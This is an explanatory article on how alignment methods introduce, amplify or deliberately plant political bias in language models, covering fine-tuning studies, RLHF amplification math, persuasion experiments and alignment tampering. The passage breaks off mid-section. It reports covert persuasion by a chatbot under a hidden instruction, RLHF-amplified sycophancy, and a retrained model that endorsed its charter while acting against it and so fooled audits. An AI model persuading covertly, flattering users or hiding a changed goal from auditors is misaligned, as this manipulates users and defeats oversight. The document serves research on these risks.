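# Bias in AI alignment methods: misuse, amplification and the values a corrector learns

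## What alignment methods do and what counts as bias

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Without adjustment it makes a poor assistant, and may respond to a question with more questions. Developers therefore adjust the model until its answers fit values they have chosen, such as helpfulness, caution or political restraint. Any technique that does this counts as an alignment method, whether it works on the training data, the model itself or the finished answer. None of these techniques determines whose values the model ends up with. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, call them "purpose-agnostic tools". For example, the procedure that teaches a model to withhold bomb-making instructions would also teach it to withhold a historical fact.

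Values, and bias with them, can enter at several points between the first training document and the text a user reads. These points can be illustrated with a single question.

### One question on its way through a model

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) uses the question "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" to explain how a model's positions change during training. The answer depends partly on what a person cares about. A question that facts can settle, such as what the current immigration rate is, would not have qualified. The researchers collected 550 such value-dependent questions on 11 topics, had models answer each one five times at successive points in training, and used another model, GPT-4o, to label every answer as supporting the topic, opposing it or neutral. The topic in the example is immigration, so an answer that rejects a halt counts as support.

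Every model starts as a base model, which developers train only to predict text in web pages, books and other documents. Nobody instructs it on immigration, but it learns the proportions of what people have written about it, including which arguments tend to follow the word "immigration" and in what tone. When asked about immigration, it produces a plausible continuation of the text, often without a clear position. Developers still have some control at this stage because they filter the documents first, mostly to remove duplicates, adult sites and low-quality text.

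In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate example answers to example questions. The examples teach it to behave like an assistant, but they also convey attitudes toward their subjects. If most of the examples about migration describe it favorably, the model will probably do so too. The people who assemble these datasets usually aim for general competence. For Alpaca, a widely used dataset, a language model expanded 175 human-written examples into about 52,000.

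The next ingredient is the preference pair, which consists of two answers to the same question, one of them marked as better by a person or another model. Suppose both answers reject a halt to immigration and the rater picks the clearer one. A model trained on that pair learns to write clearly and learns hardly anything about immigration. If one answer rejects a halt and the other defends it, the model learns a position on immigration. The value gap is the difference between the values expressed in the chosen and rejected answers. Bhatia and colleagues found little of it in two popular collections of preference pairs, where the two answers in most pairs differed in style.

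Raters cannot mark every answer a model will ever give, so developers often train a reward model, which learns from the rated pairs to score new answers. Developers build the reward model from an existing language model, and it keeps some of that model's leanings in addition to learning the raters' preferences. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. When the researchers asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Gemma version gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom". It is still unclear how much such a difference would affect an answer about immigration policy.

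Preference training then pushes the model towards answers that raters prefer or the reward model scores highly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model, and raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Both methods usually keep the model near its starting point, which limits how far a position can move. Developers can also leave the model unchanged and use the reward model to select among its answers. In best-of-N sampling, they draw N answers and keep the one with the highest score. A reward model that gave slightly higher scores to answers that welcome migrants would tilt the outcome towards them under both RLHF and best-of-N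 sampling.

A deployed chatbot usually also receives a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the operator places before the conversation and the user does not normally see. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) explains that the company uses its system prompt to discourage unsolicited political opinions, and that the prompt can make "a substantial difference". Anthropic also trains Claude to behave this way. One of the character traits it rewards is offering information or several perspectives, without taking sides, on subjects that include immigration policies. A Claude model that answers the immigration question with a survey of positions is therefore behaving as Anthropic intended.

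A corrector is a separate model that may sit between another model, called the upstream model, and the user. It takes the question and the upstream model's answer and returns a revised answer, which may be all the user sees. While a simple safety filter only passes or blocks an answer, a corrector can cut a sentence, soften a verdict or add the argument for a halt that the upstream model left out. Correctors are language models too. Each has a base model with its own leanings and learns what counts as an improvement from revisions that somebody selected.

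### Four kinds of bias

The word "bias" covers several different faults, and an answer about immigration could have any of them.

A stereotype attributes a trait to people because of the group they belong to. An answer that assumes migrants are criminals contains a stereotype, as does one that assumes they all work hard. Unequal treatment of groups is closely related to stereotyping. A US executive order in the Federal Register (2025) criticizes a model that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but complied with the same request for other races.

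Political slant is a consistent lean towards one political position, so a single answer is weak evidence of it. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen (2026) compared models with real parties on thousands of motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments, and found left-leaning or centrist tendencies and a negative bias towards right-conservative parties. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) notes that one-sided framing or selective evidence can slant an answer even when each fact in it is correct. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separates four ways an answer can be slanted: treating one position as the only defensible one, hedging one side's claims more than the other's, omitting one side's facts, and making claims about what ought to happen that go beyond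 the evidence. For example, an answer that lists four accurate drawbacks of halting immigration, but no reason why anyone might want to halt it, is slanted by omission.

Cultural skew means treating one country's norms as the default. If someone in Nairobi asks whether "we" should stop immigration, an answer about the Mexican border is skewed. Tests for bias have some of this skew too. OpenAI drew many of its topics from the platforms of the major US parties and began with American English, though its early results suggested that the same forms of bias appear in other regions. Anthropic's test also centred on US politics. Opinions that are grouped as left or right in one country may not go together in another. *People in the UK prefer a tougher approach on immigration* (2025), by the British social research institute NatCen, reports that the British public is more liberal than the American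 public on abortion and same-sex marriage but wants a harder line on immigration.

Suppression withholds facts or views. Ball and Hackemann cite Chinese chatbots, among them DeepSeek, that refuse to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Milder forms are harder to classify. *POW* (2025) maps the range of positions models will voice and finds that extreme authoritarian and right-liberal ones rarely appear, with differences between providers. A model that never adopts such a view but explains it on request suppresses much less than one that refuses to discuss it.

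### Three routes by which bias gets in

Bias can be encoded unintentionally when a model learns a lean in its data that nobody has noticed. Bhatia and colleagues labelled the Alpaca examples closest to their test questions and found that 67% supported the topic being tested. In WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots, 72.3% were neutral. Neither collection exists to teach values, but on immigration a small Llama model moved towards support after training on Alpaca and towards neutrality after training on WildChat. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in all six training collections they sampled, with ratios from 1.66 to about 6.3. Their classifier missed more left-leaning texts than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance could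 be larger. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) uses the values and habits of thought that separate left from right to explain why aligned models might drift unintentionally.

Amplification happens when an alignment step makes a bias more frequent. Measuring it requires a bias rate:

bias rate = number of answers that show the specified bias ÷ number of all answers

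If 30 of a model's 100 answers to the immigration question dismiss the case for a halt before preference training and 45 do so afterwards, the amplification is 15 percentage points. Bhatia and colleagues produced a much larger shift in an experiment with artificial pairs, in which the chosen answer always supported the topic and the rejected one always opposed it. DPO raised the average probability of a pro-immigration answer by 0.53 in a model that already leaned that way. Preference training changed positions far less with the two popular collections, where the value gap was small.

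Repurposing is the deliberate use of an alignment method to introduce a bias. Elon Musk announced that he would "fix" answers he disagreed with from Grok, his company's chatbot, and Ball and Hackemann report that the model's tone shifted soon afterwards. One route can also lead to another. Ball and Hackemann describe Western models that censor their answers in Simplified Chinese because the Chinese government has shaped so much of the text available in that script. Developers elsewhere train on this text without noticing the bias that the state deliberately introduced.

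The right remedy depends on the route. Auditing the data may expose encoding, and measuring the bias rate before and after each step will catch amplification. Neither check helps users much if the developer running it wanted the bias.

### The reference point

To compute a bias rate, someone must first decide which answers count as biased, and that requires a description of what an unbiased answer would look like. Anthropic acknowledges that no agreed definition of political bias exists. There are also philosophical reasons to doubt that one will emerge. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that the political spectrum has no neutral point, because the moderate view between left and right is itself a position, and that taking no position favours whichever side is already stronger. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) discusses the philosopher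 John Rawls's argument that neutrality of procedure, aim and effect cannot all hold at once. For example, a chatbot could apply identical rules to both sides, without being designed to help either, and still change what its users believe.

Anthropic's test uses balance between opposing sides as its reference point. The company gave each model 1,350 pairs of requests written from opposite political perspectives and graded whether it helped equally well with both requests in each pair. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% and Llama 4 scored 66%. Another test from 2025, by the firm Promptfoo, scored models on 2,500 political statements. According to *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), every model came out left of centre, with Claude Opus 4, the predecessor of Opus 4.1, closest to neutral. The two results are compatible because a model can write equally good essays for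 both sides and still agree with one side more often.

An answer to the immigration question might give half its length to the case for a halt and half to the case against, in equally careful language, and end without a verdict. Such an answer is unbiased if the measure is balance between the two sides, but it does not reflect American opinion. YouGov's *More Americans oppose than support a proposal to increase vetting procedures* reports that 12% of Americans wanted legal immigration cut to zero in December 2025, so the answer gives half its length to a view held by about an eighth of the public. The same answer might be closer to British opinion. Eastern Eye's *Nearly half of UK public supports immigration halt, poll shows* reports 45% support for admitting no more new migrants, although that poll option also required many recent arrivals to leave, so it does not isolate support for a halt.

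Another drawback of public opinion is that it changes. Gallup's *Americans' Support for Immigration Down, Still Strong*, from June 2026, reports that 35% of Americans want immigration kept at its present level, 31% want it increased and 29% want it decreased. In 2024, 55% wanted a decrease. A model that always recommended keeping immigration at its present level would have contradicted the majority in 2024 and agreed with the largest group in 2026. It would fit British opinion poorly, because 69% of respondents in YouGov's *Attitudes towards migrants from various countries have shifted* think immigration over the past ten years has been too high.

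Judging the half-and-half answer by factual accuracy can lead to yet another conclusion. If the model filled one half with a false crime statistic, the answer is balanced but wrong. Fisher and colleagues warn of this "both-sidesism", in which equal treatment makes weak claims seem more credible than they are. Accuracy alone is not enough either, since facts cannot settle how many people a country should admit. The White House's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum on the language models that US agencies buy, asks for both truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. When the evidence favours a claim associated with one party, a developer may find it hard to convince everyone that a model meets both standards.

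Some researchers let users judge whether a model is biased. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes work by the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors, who found that users overwhelmingly perceive a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. They also found that a small change to the prompt makes many models take a more neutral stance, which more users trust. This method detects only the bias that users notice, so it misses the omission of facts they have never heard of.

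A corrector cannot avoid this choice, because it needs a target to revise towards. It could replace the upstream model's answer on immigration with a refusal, which does not openly favour any side but leaves the user without an answer. It could substitute a related fact, such as the current level of immigration, though Fisher and colleagues note that readers may take a bare statement of the status quo as an endorsement. Or it could present every reasonable view, but then someone has to decide whether support for a complete halt to immigration counts as reasonable.

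## The argument that alignment methods can be turned to other ends

Ball and Hackemann argue that better alignment methods also make it easier to bias a model on purpose. Alignment researchers usually treat bias as a fault that better methods will remove. Ball and Hackemann's position paper won an award in 2026 at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's leading conferences, according to *The other side of AI safety* (2026), a news release from their university, LMU Munich.

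The argument has four premises. Alignment methods work for whatever values a developer chooses. Better methods give developers finer control over a model's answers. Some governments and companies have a motive to control information and access to the methods. Slanted answers influence the people who read them. If all four are true, progress in alignment research also helps censors and propagandists.

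Every alignment method suppresses or alters some answers, so Ball and Hackemann need a way to tell misuse from ordinary use. They count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression and access to information, or if it serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see the decision nor challenge it. They concede that some cases will stay in dispute, because societies disagree about where free speech ends and hate speech begins. The test of private interests is also hard to apply. An owner who slants a chatbot out of sincere conviction might deny having a private interest, and users can rarely see or challenge a company's alignment choices, even ones they would approve of. The argument does not cover accidental slants, however large.

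### The same training works for opposite values

The simplest way to test whether the methods favour particular values is to train one model in opposite directions. In an early attempt in 2023, the researcher David Rozado fine-tuned a GPT model, RightWingGPT, to give right-leaning answers. The Manhattan Institute's *The Perils of Political and Demographic Biases Embedded in AI Systems* puts the computing cost at only $300.

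Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, then used the same method to train three models from OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. LeftWingGPT learned from 34,434 text snippets, taken from left-leaning magazines and books and from another model's answers. A new RightWingGPT learned from 31,848 snippets of right-leaning text. DepolarizingGPT learned from 14,293 longer snippets, many from a think tank that tries to combine both sides' views. On political orientation tests, the first two models moved left and right respectively, and DepolarizingGPT scored nearer the centre. These tests are crude because they make a model pick from fixed answers, and because a score near the centre can come from moderate views or from extreme ones that cancel out.

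Preference training works in both directions too. In *PoliTune* (2024), Agiza, Mostagir and Reda trained two small open models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, on a single graphics processor. A larger model answered each question twice, once for the target ideology and once against it, so the values in the two answers were very far apart. In one right-leaning pair, about how to find credible sources on geopolitical history, the chosen answer relied on the Heritage Foundation and Fox News, and the rejected one on the New York Times and the BBC. About 2,800 right-leaning or 2,300 left-leaning pairs were enough to move the models as intended. The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning on 9,000 right-leaning examples, after which Llama's answers scored close to 20 on a scale from 0 (strongly left) to 20 (strongly right). GPT-4 scored the answers to only five prompts, two of which are identical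 in the paper's list.

More recent work has needed far less data. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 questions about economics, with answers in dry academic prose that leaned right in one version and left in another. They then asked the fine-tuned models about subjects missing from the training data, such as criminal justice and the environment, and used a model to place each answer on a political scale of length 1. The right-leaning data moved the average 0.186 to the right, and the left-leaning data moved it 0.168 to the left. Fifty answers to workplace questions, written in the style of a diversity consultant, moved it 0.152 to the left. All the datasets passed OpenAI's moderation checks.

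These experiments strongly support the claim that the methods work for any values, although a model may move further in some directions than in others. When Graham and colleagues repeated the economics experiment on Google's smaller Gemma-3, the model moved 0.09 to the left but only 0.04 to the right. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the opposite imbalance in models told to adopt a political persona. Right-authoritarian personas moved every model as intended, while left-libertarian ones had mixed effects on the economic views of the smaller models.

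### How much control each method gives

Ball and Hackemann compare three points at which someone could intervene. Filtering removes documents before the base model learns from them. Post-training covers supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Run-time control leaves the model unchanged and uses system prompts or adds separate classifiers that block certain answers.

| | Data filtering | Post-training | Run-time control |
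|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | the original training process | the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) | the running system |
| Computing cost | very high | moderate to high | negligible to moderate |
| Expertise needed | high | moderate to high | low to moderate |
| Ease of change | moderate to difficult | moderate | easy |
| Depth of change | fundamental | persistent | superficial |

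The easiest interventions also change the model least. An operator can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, but the model keeps the knowledge and tendencies it had before. Filtering the training data can remove an event so thoroughly that the model cannot describe it unless later training or the user supplies the facts. Keyword filters are enough to remove a specific event, but removing a viewpoint takes a classifier that recognises it in different wordings. Post-training falls between the two in both effort and effect. A developer can choose sympathetic raters or, with less effort, rewrite the list of principles that some companies use in place of human ratings.

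Later training can override earlier training, however. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, gave a model the fictional job of choosing ships for trade routes. They first trained it on 190 million tokens (word fragments) of documents about dispatchers who put a charter of egalitarian rules above profit. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive favoured the same ship. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%. The experiment tested a motivation taught through documents, not the removal of facts by filtering, so a censor who deletes an event from the training data may still get a lasting result.

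Some evidence suggests that control over models' political leanings is becoming finer. *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that fine-tuning can give models more specific ideologies than left or right, and that adding instructions afterwards brings little further improvement. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to shift a model's political lean in several languages without fine-tuning, by adjusting its internal signals while it answers. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* suggests that larger models can respond more strongly to political instructions, but it compares too few models to establish a trend.

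Finer control can still be imprecise. Graham and colleagues also wrote a balanced set of economics answers, but it moved GPT-4.1 to the right. When asked what it thought of Black people, their right-leaning economics model attributed the remaining disparities mainly to differences in skills and preferences. Mixing in an equal amount of neutral data removed only about half of the leftward shift, although it worked better against the rightward shift. Someone who wants a narrow slant may therefore get a broad and embarrassing one, which outsiders are more likely to notice.

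### Whether good alignment is easier to reverse

West and Aydin (2024) go further in *The AI Alignment Paradox*, arguing that aligning a model well may make it easier to turn against the values it learned. To avoid bad answers reliably, a model has to distinguish them from good ones. The more cleanly training separates the two, the less else has to change to reverse the model's behaviour. In a poorly aligned model, the distinction is mixed with other differences between answers, so trying to reverse it would be less effective.

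This opinion article sketches three ways the paradox could arise in language models. It measures none of them, though it cites an earlier paper as evidence for part of the claim. Later work has come close to the question but has not settled it. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives a mathematical account of the "Waluigi effect", the related idea that training a model to have a desirable property can make the opposite property easier to bring out. This account does not show how often real models behave this way. Baines and colleagues found that a little contrary data could override a motivation in models of several sizes and after different amounts of earlier training. This shows that the motivation was fragile, but not that stronger alignment makes a model more fragile, as the paradox predicts. Researchers could test this prediction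 by aligning copies of one model to different degrees and measuring how hard each copy's alignment is to reverse.

If West and Aydin are right, the paradox should affect censors too. The more thoroughly a government trained a model in its own values, the easier it would be for dissidents to reverse the model's values.

One objection is that alignment prevents worse harm than it causes. Ball and Hackemann agree that alignment is necessary. They point to suicides that followed conversations with poorly aligned chatbots, and to the help that an unprotected model could give criminals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, examine the same conflict for future AI that surpasses humans at virtually all intellectual work. A misaligned system of this kind might take power from humanity, while an aligned one would give enormous power to whoever controlled it. They argue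 that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of misuse, but that techniques which do not are possible in principle. If they are right, Ball and Hackemann's argument applies to current methods but might not apply to every future one.

Others might conclude that alignment research should stop, and Ball and Hackemann set out a libertarian case for this. Adults can write a radical pamphlet in Microsoft Word without Microsoft checking it, so perhaps a chatbot should not supervise them either. On this view, jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions, would protect freedom, much like the private networks people use to evade internet censorship. But ending the research would not take existing methods away from anyone, and giving a model a political slant already costs a few hundred dollars. Stopping might slow the development of finer control over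 models, but also of better protection against the harms that alignment prevents.

### Who has the motive and the access

Ball and Hackemann concentrate on governments and the companies that build large models. Governments rarely build models, but they can compel companies by law. Companies choose the data, the raters and the system prompt directly. Ball and Hackemann cite China's content rules and Elon Musk's changes to Grok as evidence that both groups already act on such motives. They pay less attention to people who fine-tune someone else's model, because these people have fewer resources and a smaller audience. The experiments with RightWingGPT and with 200 economics answers suggest that resources are no longer much of an obstacle. Finding an audience is still an obstacle, since a slanted model has little influence if hardly anyone uses it.

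Someone with a corrector could change what the users of a popular model read. West and Aydin point out that the upstream model's developer has no control over the corrector. A state that cannot afford to build its own chatbot could offer its citizens a foreign one and edit the answers before they arrive. *VISA* (2026) suggests that this is feasible, describing a small model that rewrites a text to express different values while keeping its facts. The model matched the target values about as precisely as the much larger GPT-4o and preserved the meaning better. It is meant to tailor answers to individual users, but a government could use the same ability to tailor them to its own values.

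One government's demands can also affect users in other countries. Ball and Hackemann suggest that a company might apply the strictest country's rules to everyone because separate regional versions cost more. The number of people who could be affected is also growing. In a six-country survey they cite, the share of people using generative AI every week rose from 18% to 34% between 2024 and 2025.

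Censors have means other than alignment methods. China, for example, already keeps Western chatbots out. This weakens the claim that alignment research makes censorship possible, but a ban is visible and deprives the country of a useful product. A chatbot slanted through alignment methods remains useful, and it can promote the government's view as well as hide others.

Another reply is that the law protects people in democracies. The European Union's AI Act and Digital Services Act restrict manipulative practices and require companies to report on risks. Ball and Hackemann answer that such laws work only where courts are independent and regulators can check compliance, including by foreign companies. In the United States, the constitution would probably stop the government from ordering a chatbot to censor, but its protection of free speech might also shield a company that chose to slant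 its chatbot. The legal reply is therefore stronger against state censorship in a democracy than against manipulation by a company.

### How far slanted answers move people

In experiments, people change their views after talking to a biased chatbot. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Democrats and Republicans discussed US political topics with a liberal, conservative or neutral model without being told which it was. Those who talked to a biased model moved towards its bias, whatever their own party. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Chen, Kalla and Le ran survey experiments with 19,145 people and found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

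In experiments like these, however, the researchers make sure a political conversation takes place. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested more ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot, had registered voters from three US states use it for four weeks, and then divided 3,160 of them into groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

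Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. When the researchers treated support for a monthly payment of $1,500 as a yes-or-no vote, the covert persuasion shifted it by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point estimate has a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true shift could easily be zero.

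The covert effect was small partly because the chatbot had few chances to persuade. Four in ten participants in the covert group never saw a mention of the policy, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app to create openings. When the chatbot brought it up, the sentences that named the policy came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group. More exposure did not seem to help, though. The third of participants with the most predicted openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further.

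The covert chatbot in the experiment had to work one policy into conversations about other things, whereas a slanted model can answer the political questions that users ask. In a smaller test closer to this situation, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, instructing some versions to present social media favourably and others to give a balanced view. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the covert effect, and an effect of 0.101 standard deviations remained three weeks later. Slanted answers may therefore matter more than the 1-point result suggests when people ask about politics themselves, though they seldom ask about elections. According to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite, elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026, and politics,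 policy or social issues of any kind in 5.75%.

A determined company could probably achieve more than the experiment did, because Velez and colleagues used only a restrained system prompt and did not train the model to persuade. They note that even a small effect could matter in a close election. But participants in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it, so a company that pushed harder would risk losing users.

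The experiments barely test censorship. They measure how people's opinions change when a chatbot makes an argument, whereas a censoring chatbot leaves information out. Someone who never learns that a massacre took place has not changed their mind about it, so a before-and-after opinion survey would probably not detect the omission.

### What the remedies can and cannot do

Ball and Hackemann propose audits, competition between models and greater public awareness. Auditors could inspect a company's training data and alignment policies if the law required their release. They could also test a model from outside with standard questions, without the company's cooperation. Velez and colleagues are optimistic about outside testing because covert persuasion has to appear in the chatbot's answers, where auditors can look for it.

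An audit only covers what the auditors think to ask. Graham and colleagues chose their topic categories by hand and acknowledge that they could miss shifts in areas they did not anticipate. In the ship-dispatching experiment, the model that had switched to pursuing profit discussed and endorsed the charter about as often as the one that still followed it, so an auditor who only talked to the two models would have struggled to tell them apart. Even a successful audit cannot force a change if the company is outside the auditors' jurisdiction or the government ordered the slant.

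Competition lets users switch from a biased chatbot to another one. Ball and Hackemann compare this to journalism, where no single newspaper is neutral and readers can choose between several. Competition does not help people whose government permits only approved models. Competing companies' chatbots may also have similar political leanings. Rozado gave 11 political tests to 24 chatbots from a wide range of organisations, and on most of the tests, most of the chatbots scored left of centre. Users also don't necessarily leave a biased chatbot. Participants in the covert group of the basic-income experiment said they were less inclined to keep using theirs, but they sent about as many messages as the other participants during the eight weeks.

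Making people aware that AI models can be used to persuade them is the protection with the best experimental support. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans talk to a model that tried to change their political views. Some first read a short warning that developers can instruct models to persuade and that models may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in opinion by about 48%. Also telling people which side the model would argue for made no significant further difference.

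About half of the persuasive effect survived, though, even when people had read the warning just before the conversation. The content of the warning probably matters too, since learning that a machine wrote a message seems to protect people less than learning that the machine may have an agenda. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, reports an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, although most participants believed the labels. People given either kind of notice still lack any facts that the model has left out.

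Ball and Hackemann also want alignment researchers to be more aware of how others could use their work. Many conferences now ask for a statement of a paper's social impact, but the guidelines of the conference that gave them the award let many authors meet this requirement with a single stock sentence. Fuller statements might persuade some researchers to change what they publish, but they would not restrain a government or company that already has the methods.

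## How preference training amplifies a bias

Preference training can make a model more slanted even when the developer wants no slant. It makes high-scoring answers more common, along with any habit that tends to accompany them. A small difference in score can have a large effect on how often the habit appears.

### From rated pairs to a changed model

Most reward models rely on an assumption about raters called the Bradley–Terry model. Every answer has a score, r, and the chance that a rater picks answer A over answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

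P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance. A lead of 1 point gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 points gives it 95%. Training looks for scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of this loss over all the preference pairs:

loss = −log P(chosen beats rejected)

The loss depends on which answer won, not on why. If the winning answers about immigration are usually more accurate and also friendlier to migrants, the reward model can lower its loss by rewarding accuracy, friendliness to migrants, or both.

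RLHF then trains the language model to maximise:

average reward − β × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the new model's probabilities move away from the old ones. This penalty keeps the model from abandoning normal language in pursuit of a high score. The developer chooses β, and a lower β makes moving cheaper. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives the ideal solution:

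new probability = old probability × e^(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all the answers to a question add up to 1. DPO is designed to reach the same solution. It replaces each answer's score in the Bradley–Terry loss with β × log(new probability ÷ old probability).

Suppose 20% of a model's answers to the immigration question dismiss the case for a halt, and the reward model scores all of these higher than the rest by the same advantage. The odds of a biased answer start at 20 to 80, or 0.25, and preference training multiplies them by e^(advantage ÷ β).

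| Reward advantage of biased answers | Odds multiplied by | New odds | New bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 1β | 2.7 | 0.68 | 40% |
| 3β | 20 | 5.0 | 83% |
| 5β | 148 | 37 | 97% |

The effect of a reward advantage depends on its size relative to β, so a weak preference among raters can greatly increase a bias. If raters choose the biased answer 52.5% of the time, its reward is only 0.1 points higher. With β at 0.02, that advantage equals 5β and raises the bias rate from 20% to 97%. Real training usually stops before it reaches the ideal solution, so the formula describes the limit that training approaches more than the result of a particular run.

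In best-of-N sampling, which has no β, the number of drafts N determines how strong the selection is. If the reward model always scores biased drafts higher than unbiased ones, the selected answer is unbiased only when all N drafts are. With a starting bias rate of 20%, the rate after selection is 1 − 0.8^N, which is 59% for four drafts and 97% for sixteen.

### The condition for amplification

Real answers vary in quality, so biased and unbiased ones have overlapping scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens in this general case. Sycophancy, in their definition, means agreeing with a user's false belief, but their result holds for any behaviour. In the ideal solution, the bias rate on a question rises if and only if bias and e^(reward ÷ β) are positively correlated among the starting model's answers. When every answer is either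 biased or not, the change is:

change in bias rate = p × (1 − p) × (M_biased − M_unbiased) ÷ M_all

Here p is the starting bias rate, and each M is the average of e^(reward ÷ β) over the biased answers, the unbiased answers or all answers. Training therefore amplifies the bias only if the biased answers have the higher average and the starting model gives both kinds of answer. If the starting model almost never gives a biased answer, p × (1 − p) is close to zero and the rate barely changes, unless the reward gap is very large.

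When β is high, the average rewards of biased and unbiased answers are enough to predict whether training will amplify or reduce the bias. But at low β the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring answers, so a few exceptional biased answers can outweigh many mediocre ones, and a developer who checks only average scores could miss the problem. Best-of-N similarly amplifies a bias that is overrepresented among the top-ranked drafts.

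In theory, the gap between biased and unbiased answers can come only from pairs that contain one of each. This would help explain why Bhatia and colleagues saw little change when the value gap was small.

Shapira and colleagues measured how common such gaps are, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Best-of-N sampling made the model more sycophantic on these questions and less sycophantic on the rest. The same reward model can therefore amplify a bias on some questions and reduce it on others, and an overall average could hide both effects.

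The same analysis suggests a remedy, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward of every biased answer:

penalty = β × log(M_biased ÷ M_unbiased), or zero if this is negative

In the example above with an advantage of 3β, the penalty is also 3β, so the bias rate stays at 20%. The correction prevents amplification but doesn't remove the original bias. Shapira and colleagues prove that no other correction that prevents amplification changes the trained model less, though they have not tested it in training. The correction also needs a reliable way to detect biased answers. They point out that selective framing can conceal a stance, and that a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's errors.

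### An experiment that tied bias to quality

*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) tests what happens when a model's biased answers are also its better ones. Preference pairs usually consist of the trained model's own answers, so its habits shape the data that will train it. Hahm and colleagues use the term "alignment tampering" for cases where this leads RLHF to reinforce an undesired behaviour. The model does not have to know it is being trained, although the name suggests intent.

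The bias was frequent use of the word "AI", which is harmless and easy to count. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on two kinds of answer to prompts containing the phrase "can you". Half the answers were accurate and safe but mentioned "AI" in nearly every sentence. The other half left the word out and told the user to do something harmful. For prompts without the phrase, the training examples left the word out. The fine-tuned model used "AI" in 42.4% of its answers to prompts with the phrase and 11.8% of its answers to other prompts.

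The researchers then ran an ordinary alignment process on this model. It wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst became a preference pair. Only the chosen answer contained "AI" in 41.21% of the pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.12%. When answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the version without "AI" in 79.4% of comparisons, so the skew did not come from a preference for the word itself. Human raters produced a similar skew. Twenty people picked the best and worst answers to about 1,000 prompts, and only the best answer contained "AI" in 36.05% of cases, against 1.31% for the reverse.

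The reward model trained on GPT-4.1's rankings learned to favour the word "AI". When Hahm and colleagues gave it new pairs of answers that matched in content, it scored the answer with "AI" higher in 76.9% of pairs. The average scores were 5.84 with the word and 5.23 without.

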